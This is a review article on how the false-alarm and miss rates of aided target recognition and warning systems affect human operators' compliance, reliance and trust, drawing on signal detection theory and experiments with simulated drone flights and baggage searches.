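# False Alarms, Misses and Soldiers' Reliance on Automated Target Recognition

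## How one threshold produces two kinds of error

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that detects or classifies possible targets in sensor data, such as thermal images, radar returns or sonar. When a person decides what to do about the target, it is usually called aided target recognition (AiTR). The aid might draw a box around a vehicle on a gunner's screen or sound a tone in a drone operator's headset. The operator then looks and either fires, reports or moves on.

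No such aid is free of error, but the people who configure it can choose, within limits, which errors it makes. An aid set to mark nearly everything that resembles a target will produce many false alarms, while one set to mark only the clearest cases will miss real targets. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have compared the two settings in many experiments because the setting affects the operator's behaviour as well as the software's output. Operators may stop acting on alerts after too many false alarms, or stop searching for themselves once they are used to a dependable aid.

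### Four outcomes and a cutoff

A target is either present or absent, and the aid either signals or stays silent, which gives four possible outcomes. A signal is a hit if a target is present and a false alarm if not, while silence is a miss if a target is present and a correct rejection if not.

Target recognition software usually calculates a score before it gives an answer. The neural network in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), for instance, draws boxes around armed people in images and attaches a probability to each box. A box counts as a detection only if its probability clears a confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the software detect more of the real targets, but also mark more rocks and unarmed bystanders as targets, because it doesn't make the software any better at telling them apart.

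Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, treats how well the aid tells targets from other objects as a separate property, called sensitivity. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes the simplest version, for a weapon system that must engage targets and leave everything else alone. Each object gets one score. The scores of targets form one bell curve, and the scores of everything else (the "noise") form another. The two curves have the same spread and overlap, but the target curve sits further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the aid can do no better than guess.

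The threshold is a cutoff somewhere along the scale of scores. The part of the target curve to the right of the cutoff is the hit rate, H, and the part of the noise curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate, F. Anyone who knows these two rates can work back to the sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A proportion of 50% lies at zero, the mean, and 95% lies 1.64 standard deviations above it. An aid with 95% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.9. An aid with 73% hits and 1% false alarms has a d′ of 0.61 + 2.33, which is also about 2.9. The two aids could be the same detector with its cutoff set in two places. At the lenient setting, a score just high enough to trigger an alert is about 0.6 times as likely to come from a target as from noise. At the strict setting, such a score is about 12 times as likely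 to come from a target as from noise.

### The same detector on 1,000 scenes

The chance that an alert is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which a target is present. If an operator watches 1,000 scenes and 20 contain a target, the base rate is 2%.

| | Lenient threshold (95% hits, 10% false alarms) | Strict threshold (73% hits, 1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 19 | about 15 |
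| Misses | 1 | about 5 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Correct rejections | 882 | about 970 |
| Alerts that are right | 16% | 60% |
| Silences that are right | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| All answers that are right | 90% | 98.5% |

The share of alerts that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a target is present when the aid signals. The share of silences that are right is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that no target is present when the aid is silent. With p for the base rate, Bayes' rule gives both:

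PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

PPV is low at the lenient setting because there are 49 empty scenes for every scene with a target, so false alarms on a tenth of the empty scenes far outnumber correct alerts. This surprises most people, since an aid that finds 95% of targets sounds as if its alerts should be right 95% of the time. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives an airport example. A luggage scanner recognises 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags, but only one bag in a hundred holds a threat, so an alarm is right only 16% of the time. Du and colleagues note that people find this calculation hard, partly because they neglect the base rate and partly because they confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. Their experiment, in which 60 participants did a simulated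 drone surveillance task, suggests that it matters which figure operators get. Participants who learned the predictive values, or the aid's overall success rate, depended on it more appropriately and scored higher than those who learned its hit and correct-rejection rates.

The overall rate of success, which experimenters call reliability, can be high even when an aid misses many targets. In the table it is 98.5% for the strict setting and 90% for the other, although the strict setting misses five times as many targets. An aid that never signalled would miss every target but still be right in 980 of the 1,000 scenes, a reliability of 98%.

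Designers typically assume that misses are worse than false alarms and set the threshold low to avoid misses, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. When the dangerous event is rare, a low threshold produces many false alarms, and in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false. Experiments can hide this effect when they make real events common. In Wickens and Colcombe's two experiments, student pilots watched a display of nearby traffic on which 46 of 80 aircraft were real conflicts. An aid with a neutral threshold caught 36 of the 46 conflicts and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 34 aircraft. An aid with a lower threshold caught 42 and wrongly flagged 16. By the formula above, PPV fell only from 78% to 72%, compared with a fall from 60% to 16% in the 1,000 scenes.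 A soldier watching a mostly empty landscape would see far more false alerts than a participant for whom more than half of the events are real.

Researchers call an aid false-alarm-prone when its threshold makes most of its errors false alarms, and miss-prone when most are misses. These labels also depend on the base rate. Even the strict setting in the table gives twice as many false alarms as misses. The threshold would have to rise until the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.6% before misses (about seven) outnumbered false alarms (about six).

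### Compliance and reliance

PPV matters to an operator who has just received an alert, and NPV matters to one looking at a screen with no alert. The engineering researcher Joachim Meyer based his account of warnings on this difference, separating compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting as if a target is present when the aid signals, and reliance is acting as if no target is present when the aid is silent. "Dependence" covers both. In Meyer's example, a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who acts when the light comes on complies with it, and a pilot who takes no precautions while the light is dark relies on it. Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment in which people made poor use of a warning system's information whether or not the warnings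 were valid, and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

Under Meyer's analysis, a rational user who knows how the aid performs should base compliance only on how often alerts are right (PPV) and reliance only on how often silence is right (NPV). The aid's record of misses should not affect the response to an alert, nor its record of false alerts the response to silence. Moving a real detector's threshold shifts both values together, so a clean test needs aids that differ in one value and share the other. Experimenters can build such aids by scripting the errors.

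The prediction allows a rational soldier to disagree with the aid, because soldiers can usually look at the scene too. Douer and Meyer treat the soldier as a second detector with its own cutoff. After an alert, the rational soldier lowers that cutoff and accepts weaker evidence of a target, and after silence the soldier raises it. In the table, the odds after an alert at the lenient setting are 98 to 19 against a target, so the soldier's own look must favour "target" by a factor of about five before a target becomes more likely than not. An alert at the strict setting already makes a target more likely than not. After silence, the soldier's look must favour "target" by a factor of 882 at the lenient setting and somewhat under 200 at the strict one. These figures treat the two errors as equally bad, and a soldier who feared a miss more than a false alarm would need less evidence in every case.

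A soldier and an aid together can do better than either alone. Douer and Meyer give the upper limit of their combined d′ as the square root of d′(human)² + d′(aid)². A soldier with a d′ of 1.5 and the aid above, with 2.9, could together reach at most 3.3, and a little less in practice because a yes-or-no alert omits the aid's underlying score. The formula assumes that the soldier and the aid draw on uncorrelated information, which is optimistic on a battlefield, where the same camouflage or smoke may hide a target from both the eye and the camera.

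People also fall short of the ceiling for reasons of their own. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, with a red or green cue before each image. The cues had a d′ of 3.03, but the students reached only 2.05 and 2.39 in the two aided blocks, so they would have done better by following every cue.

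Wiczorek and colleagues also quantified the two behaviours in that experiment by measuring each person's cutoff without the aid, after a red cue and after a green cue. Compliance was the drop in the cutoff after red and reliance was the rise after green, so a person who ignored the aid would score zero on both. These scores measure what people do and don't directly measure how much they trust the aid. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review with a lead author from the US Army Research Laboratory, count this as an advantage, because people sometimes report high trust in an aid and then do the job by hand, or report low trust and rely on a poor aid when they are busy.

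Meyer's prediction is a standard for judging behaviour, but actual behaviour departs from it. Several experiments, including one by Wiczorek and colleagues, found that false alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance.

### Crying wolf and checking too little

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or rarer response to alerts, including true ones, after many false alarms. It is known in the research literature largely through the work of the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) reports a series of experiments on what he called the false alarm effect. Participants received successive warnings of an electric shock, and in some experiments they could protect themselves at any time before it arrived. Breznitz studied their fear and their protective behaviour, and tried to restore the warnings' credibility by explaining what had caused the false ones. Bliss's psychology dissertation,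 *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), applied the idea to people's reactions to alarms. The effect does not appear everywhere. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county in the southeastern United States did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Those residents also believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. The tornado result is weak evidence about soldiers, because an operator who checks a screen after every alert has a much better view of the aid's errors than a householder who hears a siren and sees no tornado. Ignoring an alert can also be rational. Where only 16% of alerts are right, Meyer's rational user complies less too, and the harm is that true alerts go unanswered along with false ones.

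When the aid gives no alarm, the matching problem is complacency, in which the operator checks the raw scene too little because he expects the aid to catch what matters. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) claimed the first empirical evidence that complacency damages performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. For some participants the share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed the failures efficiently,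 whatever the routine's reliability. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they ordinarily do for a drone pilot or a vehicle crew. How much checking is too little is a matter of judgement, however. At the lenient setting in the 1,000 scenes, the aid has missed a target in only about one of every 883 scenes where it stays silent, and an operator with other urgent work may be right not to check most of them.

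A lenient threshold has two opposing effects on a busy operator's attention. As Wickens and Colcombe point out, it lets operators leave the raw scene alone while the aid is silent. But it also interrupts them more often, and they will probably check most of those alerts eventually, even if they delay. Which effect is larger has to be determined by experiment.

### Aids that look for friends

So far the signal has meant "target", but some aids detect friends instead. Du and colleagues describe one from an experiment on telling friend from foe. It was always correct when it identified a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it marked "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. A miss by this aid is a comrade marked "unknown", and a false alarm would be an enemy marked "friendly". Compliance means holding fire when the aid marks a soldier "friendly", and reliance means treating "unknown" as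 "not one of ours" and perhaps shooting. So a soldier may kill a comrade by believing either a target detector's false alarm or a friend identifier's miss. A designer whose main worry is friendly fire would therefore raise the target detector's threshold and lower the friend identifier's.

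## Simulated drone flights at the University of Illinois

In the early 2000s the US Army paid for a series of experiments at the University of Illinois on people flying drones with imperfect aids. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, of the university's Aviation Human Factors Division, worked under a subcontract from Micro Analysis and Design of Boulder, Colorado. Their first study, *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (2002), examined the workload of an operator with a single drone. Later experiments added an aid and varied the kind of mistake it made.

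In most of these experiments with simulated drones, or unmanned air vehicles (UAVs), the aid monitored gauges showing the health of the drone's systems and sounded an alert when a reading went out of range. It did not look for targets. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) explains this choice. Pilots usually rank system monitoring below their other tasks, so it is a natural job to give to an alarm. Interviews with experts on the Army's Hunter and Shadow drones also suggested that system failures could plausibly be frequent. Like any other detector, a gauge alarm can miss a real event or raise a false alarm, so the researchers expected the results to apply to collision warnings and other alerts. The system failures in these experiments therefore stand in for targets, and the gauges for the scene.

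### Gauge alarms in flight

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each participant steered a simulated drone through a mission while searching the ground for targets and monitoring the gauges. The gauges had green and red zones, so participants could tell at a glance whether an alert was true. With low-reliability aids, false alarms were associated with worse performance on the gauges, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks.

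Meyer's distinction predicts this pattern, since false alarms should delay a pilot's look at the gauges, while misses should make the pilot keep checking them at the expense of the search. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent". Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, later interpreted the same data more cautiously. Misses had affected only reliance, but false alarms appeared to affect both, and the measures of the other tasks were too weak to settle the question.

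In the eye-tracking version of the experiment, thirty-nine student pilots flew one practice leg and nine test legs. On each leg they flew to a set location, circled it with the camera and answered a question, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. Along the way they searched for small camouflaged targets and watched the gauges, which showed ten failures during the mission. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that the experimenters called 60% reliable. Over the ten failures, the false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm. The experimenters told the pilots whether their aid's threshold leaned toward false alarms or misses, but not how often it erred.

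In the table, a "busy" pilot was inspecting a target through the camera and a "quiet" one was simply flying.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
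| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, quiet | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of looking time spent on the ground image, quiet | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, quiet | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When pilots were not busy, all four groups caught every failure, and those with an aid reported failures sooner, in 2.2 to 3.4 seconds rather than 7.2. When pilots were busy, both imperfect aids were worse than none. The false-alarm-prone aid signalled nine of the ten failures, but busy pilots using it caught fewer than half, while busy pilots with no aid caught 92%. Eye movements help explain why busy pilots with this aid were slow to report failures. After an alert, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, and on average about seven more seconds passed before they reported anything. Pilots with the perfect aid reported almost as soon as they looked. Wickens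 and colleagues interpret the extra seconds as time spent checking that the alert was true. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so the high miss rate had not slowed their response to alerts.

While the aid was silent, the miss-prone group spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no aid, but did not detect failures any better. The extra time came mostly from the ground image, and this group found the fewest camouflaged targets, although the differences in target detection only approached significance (p = 0.10). Meyer's analysis does not predict the 11.3% for the false-alarm-prone group. Their aid missed only one failure, so they should have looked at the gauges about as rarely as the perfect-aid group. Instead they looked about twice as much, no less than pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms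 had made these pilots distrust the aid in general.

This evidence is thin, with only around ten pilots per group and ten failures per pilot. Three false alarms in a mission also seem too few to teach anyone to ignore an alert. The pilots knew before take-off that their aid would be prone to false alarms, so the briefing may explain some of their reluctance.

### An aid for a hard target search

In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) used the imperfect aid for the target search instead of the gauges. The aid detected military targets while the operator also looked for them, which makes this study the closest in the series to a soldier's use of ATR. The search was very difficult, unlike reading a red and green gauge. The experimenters varied the aid's threshold and whether the operator should give priority to the aided task or the one done at the same time.

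An aid with a reliability of only 0.6 helped here, although aids described as equally reliable had hurt busy pilots' performance in the flights with gauge alarms. The difference is probably that unaided people read simple gauges well but are much worse at finding hidden vehicles. In the formula for a soldier and an aid together, a mediocre aid likewise adds little to an operator with a high d′ and much more to one with a low d′.

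Setting the threshold high or low had only some of the effects that would be expected from compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues reported that false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did. If compliance and reliance were independent, misses should have caused most of the disruption, because the operator of a miss-prone aid has to keep searching without a prompt.

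Wickens, Dixon and Johnson also found that directing attention to a false-alarm-prone aid made the combined performance of human and aid worse. If many alerts are false, training operators who ignore them to pay more attention to the aid will lead them to search more ambiguous images that contain no target, leaving less time for their other tasks. The effects of changing priorities were larger with the miss-prone aid, so a commander's instructions about what matters most may also change how much an operator searches when such an aid gives no alert.

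In 2005, Levinthal and Wickens extended the work from one drone to operators who supervised two or four with imperfect automation. Dixon and colleagues report similar effects in that setting, so the added harm from false alarms does not seem limited to pilots with a single aircraft.

### Thirty-two errors of one kind

In the gauge-alarm flights, each pilot met only two or three errors of the main kind, and the other tasks gave only coarse measures of where the pilots' attention went. Dixon and colleagues therefore designed a simpler experiment without a drone, published in a journal in 2007. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Illinois did two tasks on one screen and were told to treat them as equally important. In the task at the top of the screen, they used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on a target. The ball quickly floated towards the edge if they stopped correcting it.

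The gauge below took some mental work to read. A yellow bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two boxes gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation from it. If the boxes read 5,500 and 800, for example, a reading above 6,300 or below 4,700 was a failure, and the participant had to press a key as fast as possible. Both values changed at the start of every trial, so participants could not memorize which readings were failures. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and any failure began 5 to 12 seconds in. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the participant had answered correctly.

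Each participant did 20 practice trials and 80 that counted, half of them with a failure. One group of eight worked without an aid, and the other three groups had an aid that said "one" aloud when it detected a failure. The aid was always right for one of these groups and right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%) for the other two.

| Outcome over 80 trials | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
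| Hits | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| Correct rejections | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | 0.56 | 1 |
| NPV | 1 | 0.56 |

Only 40 of the false-alarm-prone aid's 72 alerts were correct, but it was always correct when it stayed silent. The miss-prone aid had the reverse pattern, with alerts that were always correct and silences that were correct 40 times in 72. Both aids had a d′ of about 1.4 if half an error is substituted for zero errors, as Dixon and colleagues did for participants with perfect scores. Participants without an aid reached 3.03, so a person who ignored either aid would have done far better than one who followed it. The best possible combination of person and aid would have reached only about 3.3, according to the square-root formula.

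The experimenters told participants whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would make. A rational participant with the false-alarm-prone aid would ignore the gauge until they heard the voice alert, then read it carefully. A participant with the miss-prone aid would press the key as soon as they heard the alert, but would have to watch the gauge the rest of the time.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
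|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time on trials with a true alert | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

The miss-prone group behaved much as Meyer's rational user would. They answered true alerts as fast as the people with the perfect aid, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed because they were reading the gauge themselves. This watchfulness also led them to report a failure in 18% of the trials in which the aid was correctly silent. Their d′ was lower than the unaided group's, but not significantly.

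People with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than four times as long to respond to a true alert as people with the miss-prone aid, and they were slower than people with no aid. Dixon and colleagues interpret this as a cry-wolf effect. These participants still agreed with 93% of true alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge. Some of the delay was rational, because an alert that is right 56% of the time needs a check.

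The accuracy figures lead to a different conclusion from the response times. These participants agreed with 35% of the false alarms, or about 11 of 32, but wrongly reported a failure in only 8% of the trials in which the aid was silent. Altogether they reported a failure in about 12 of the 40 trials without one, compared with about seven for the miss-prone group. They missed about three of the 40 real failures, compared with one or two. Most of the loss in d′ therefore came from people who believed false alarms rather than ignored true ones. Dixon and colleagues cite the 35% as a sign of low compliance, and it is low compared with the 93% for true alerts. But a soldier who accepted a third of an aid's false targets after looking at them would be dangerous, however slowly he did it. The gauge was hard to read, and participants who couldn't decide by eye may have relied on the alert.

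Evidence about reliance came from the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only from the start of a trial until a failure or a false alarm began. Every aid was silent during that time, so the error shows how much attention people were diverting to the gauge without a prompt. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have given the ball their whole attention until the voice spoke, and their tracking until then should have matched the perfect-aid group's.

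The false-alarm-prone group had the worst mean tracking error of the four groups, at 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group. The technical report gives 98 for the unaided group and 131 for the perfect-aid group, but it also states that the perfect aid improved tracking, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, the false-alarm-prone group did much worse than both. Dixon and colleagues repeated the analysis using only trials with no failure and no alert, and the false-alarm-prone group was again significantly worse than the perfect-aid group, though this check used only eight trials per person in the false-alarm-prone group. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not significant. False alarms therefore reduced reliance about as much as misses did, although they gave people no reason to doubt the aid when it was silent.

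People with the false-alarm-prone aid went along with its correct silences 92% of the time, almost the same as the perfect-aid group's 93%, but they reached those answers by attending to the gauge rather than trusting the silence. If the experiment had recorded only final decisions, false alarms would have seemed to leave reliance intact.

Dixon and colleagues suggested several reasons for the spillover. The false-alarm-prone aid spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, against 40 for the perfect aid, and sudden sounds can disrupt another task by themselves. False alarms are also annoying and easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole aid. Or participants may have glanced at the gauge in advance so that they had an answer partly ready when the voice spoke. Such preparation would not be a sign of distrust, and it makes sense when nine trials in ten bring an alert that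 needs checking. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the group responded so slowly, but people who check every alert would be slow even if they had prepared. Later experiments have tried to separate these explanations.

The groups had only eight people each, and the miss-prone group had seven after the researchers dropped one for unusually poor tracking. Dixon and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that compliance and reliance are separate processes. A single level of trust, which false alarms damage more than misses, might produce the same pattern.

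Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to a battlefield. The participants were students who read a gauge for about 40 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The red flash after each wrong answer showed participants every miss they had let through. A drone operator who flies past a hidden vehicle will often never learn of it, and so has no reason to start checking. The miss-prone group's near-perfect record of overruling its aid probably depended on the briefing and the feedback, so the experiment is weak evidence about complacency in the field.

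The error rates were also extreme. The false-alarm-prone aid raised an alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure, and no army would field a detector like that. Its PPV of 56% is not low for a search for rare targets, however, since the lenient aid in the 1,000 scenes had a PPV of only 16%. The aid was unrealistic because it never missed a failure, whereas a real detector with a low threshold still misses some targets.

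### The 70% crossover

While they ran these experiments, Wickens and Dixon also pooled the results of earlier studies, their own and others', to compare how well people performed with imperfect diagnostic aids and with no aid. Their synthesis, which first appeared in 2005 as a technical report titled *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?*, found that the benefit of an aid disappeared at a reliability of 0.70, and that below this an aid was worse than none. A chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, adds that operators often ignore alerts from aids that are less than about 70% reliable.

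In the Illinois experiments, aids that were 60% reliable were sometimes better than no aid and sometimes worse. In the gauge-alarm flights, they harmed the performance of busy pilots but helped those with less to do report failures sooner. In the difficult target search, the aid was better than none. In the 2007 experiment, the false-alarm-prone aid was clearly worse than no aid, while the miss-prone aid was about as good as none on the gauge task. An average crossover therefore leaves out large differences due to the difficulty of the task, the operator's workload and the kind of error. Later researchers tested the figure on battlefield images.

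Reliability is also hard to compare between studies. In the flights, the 60% was based on four errors against ten failures, excluding the long stretches in which the aid was correctly silent. In the 2007 experiment, the 60% was based on 80 separate trials, half of which had no failure. If the flight experiment had counted its quiet minutes in the same way, its aids would have had much higher reliability. The problem is worse in the field, where targets are rare. Both aids in the 1,000 scenes are well above the crossover, even the lenient one, whose alerts are mostly false.

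Wickens and Colcombe, however, found that the lower threshold on their traffic display, which gave four false alarms for every miss, improved both accuracy and performance on the concurrent task. They concluded that designers were justified in accepting more false alarms, since miss-prone systems appeared to hurt performance. Their aid was 75% reliable, and 72% of its alerts were true, compared with only 56% in the 2007 experiment. That difference may be why participants in the 2007 experiment did so much worse.

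But the share of true alerts cannot fully explain how pilots responded. In the gauge-alarm flights, about three in four alerts were right (nine true to three false), yet busy pilots still took 16 seconds to look. Monitoring the gauges was their least important task, so an alert could wait. A warning from an aid that watches for attackers around a vehicle would be much harder to put off.

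## Why false alarms spill over: later experiments up to 2026

In the 2007 Illinois experiment, people whose aid never missed a failure still attended to the gauge while the aid was silent, as if its false alarms had made them distrust its silence too. Researchers have concentrated on two explanations. One is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. When an alert sounds and the gauge reads normal, operators know at once that the aid was wrong, but they notice a miss only if they happen to be looking. People may therefore register more of an aid's false alarms than of its misses, and judge it accordingly. The other is that people have one general level of trust in the aid, so false alarms lower their trust in everything it does.

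Both explanations could be true, but experimenters can test them by making misses as visible as false alarms. If false alarms do more harm only because they are easier to notice, the two kinds of error should do equal harm. If people's behaviour depends on a single, general level of trust in the system, misses should also make them less willing to act on alerts. Meyer's analysis predicts neither result, however visible the errors are.

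### Errors of equal visibility

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing*, had people search X-ray images of baggage with an aid that gave its judgement as a text message on every trial. Feedback followed each trial, so a miss was as easy to see as a false alarm. False alarms still led to worse performance and less use of the aid than misses. In a second experiment, the gap narrowed when false alarms appeared as neutral messages rather than as explicit misjudgements. They inferred that a false alarm weighs more in people's minds than a miss, even when it is no easier to see.

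Wiczorek and colleagues objected that each aid in this experiment and the 2007 one made only one kind of error, which might have caused the spillover. They therefore built four aids that made both kinds of error and had 15 students use each one to search for a digit in blurred grids. Every image came with a red or green cue, and students got feedback after every answer. In the table below, the last two columns follow from the predictive values and the 50% base rate.

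| Aid | Red cues that were right (PPV) | Green cues that were right (NPV) | Targets caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker green cue | 90% | 75% | 69% | 8% |
| Stronger green cue | 90% | 95% | 95% | 11% |
| Weaker red cue | 75% | 90% | 92% | 31% |
| Stronger red cue | 95% | 90% | 89% | 5% |

The two aids at the top differed in how often the green cue was right, which made no significant difference to how far people followed the red one. The two at the bottom differed in the red cue, and this did change how the students responded to green. A green cue made them more cautious about reporting a target when the red cue was stronger but had no effect when it was weaker, although green was right 90% of the time for both groups. This difference appeared in the first 100 aided trials and did not change significantly in the second 100.

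False alarms therefore reduced reliance even though misses were equally visible, and misses did not reduce compliance. If users had a single level of trust in the aid, misses would have reduced compliance too. The aid with the weaker red cue was also less accurate overall, at about 81% against 92%, so its users may have trusted it less for that reason. But the aids with the weaker and stronger green cues differed in overall accuracy by the same amount, and compliance was no lower with the weaker green cue. With only 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of misses on compliance.

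Wiczorek and colleagues concluded that noticeability, "at least in its simpler form", could not explain their results. They suggested that people may pay closer attention when an alert appears and so remember false alarms more vividly. Or people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so that any loss of trust makes them check for themselves. The scoring gave the students no reason for such a fear, since every wrong answer lost them 10 points, but the buttons were labelled "threat" and "no threat", which may have encouraged it. Reliance may also simply be more fragile than compliance. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in PPV.

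The asymmetry does not appear in every experiment. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) describes another simulated baggage search, with an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. A point system encouraged some participants to report a threat readily, others to be cautious and others to be neutral. Whichever approach the points encouraged, participants reported a target faster with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's account of compliance would predict. But neither the speed nor the accuracy results showed that false alarms did more harm in general.

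### Trust, choice and risk

If distrust spreads from alerts to silence, people's trust ratings should help to predict both responses. Eric Chancey tested this idea at Old Dominion University in Virginia, starting from a theory by Lee and See (2004) in which trust rests on information about how well the aid does its job (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers intended it for (purpose). Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), argues that trust affects behaviour only if operators face a noticeable choice about depending on the aid and recognise a risk in not doing so. An alert forces that choice, but when the aid is silent, operators can carry on with their other work without deciding anything. Chancey therefore expected trust to explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not the effect of misses on reliance.

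In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people did a simulated flight task while responding to a warning system. Each person worked with a 90% reliable system and a 60% reliable one, either false-alarm-prone or miss-prone, and half worked under higher risk. The paper reports that the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. Meyer's analysis predicts this pattern, but the 2007 experiment did not find it.

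The researchers then ran mediation analyses, which estimate how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Trust accounted for part of the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence favoured trust having no such role in the link between misses and reliance. Chancey and Handley concluded that people respond separately to alerts and to silence, but that trust governs only the response to alerts. They rejected the idea that compliance and reliance reflect two types of trust, one in alerts and one in silence.

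The high-risk group complicates this conclusion, because it was the only group in which the analysis also found that false alarms affected reliance indirectly, through trust. According to the dissertation, false alarms lowered people's view of the system's performance, which lowered other aspects of trust and, in turn, reliance. An indirect effect can exist without a detectable overall effect if it is weak or if something else offsets it. False alarms may therefore spill over mainly when depending on the aid is dangerous, as it usually is for a soldier. This would be hard to test fully in a laboratory, where no participant is in real danger.

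Mediation analysis also relies on correlations between what people report and what they do, so it can't prove that trust causes the behaviour. In an earlier master's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey (2013) found that other variables might predict people's responses better than trust did, and warned against assuming that trust is the main link. In another experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people could accept or reject an automated adviser's suggestions. The correlation between their rated trust and their compliance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in compliance.

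### The 2026 drone experiment

Jackson, Sato and colleagues, a group that included Chancey, combined the two lines of work in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026). They made misses and false alarms equally visible and measured several aspects of trust. In the study, 68 people did a simulated drone-monitoring task with an aid that warned of collisions. The research was for "advanced air mobility", the planned use of highly automated aircraft to carry goods and passengers, so the aid looked for hazards rather than enemies, but it made the same kinds of errors as a target recogniser.

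*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation by one of the experimenters, describes four versions of the aid. One was always right and the other three were right 70% of the time. One of those three was prone to false alarms, one was prone to misses and one apparently had no bias towards either error. Participants rated their trust on a general questionnaire and on another that covered Chancey's three bases of trust. The experimenters measured compliance as the rate of agreement with the aid's signals and reliance as the rate of agreement with its silences.

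Trust was lower with every imperfect aid than with the perfect one, and it grew during the experiment only among users of the perfect aid. False alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts, both on the general scale and on all three bases of trust. If false alarms were inherently worse for trust, they should have lowered it more here too. The result therefore supports the idea that false alarms have often seemed more damaging partly because they are more noticeable, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

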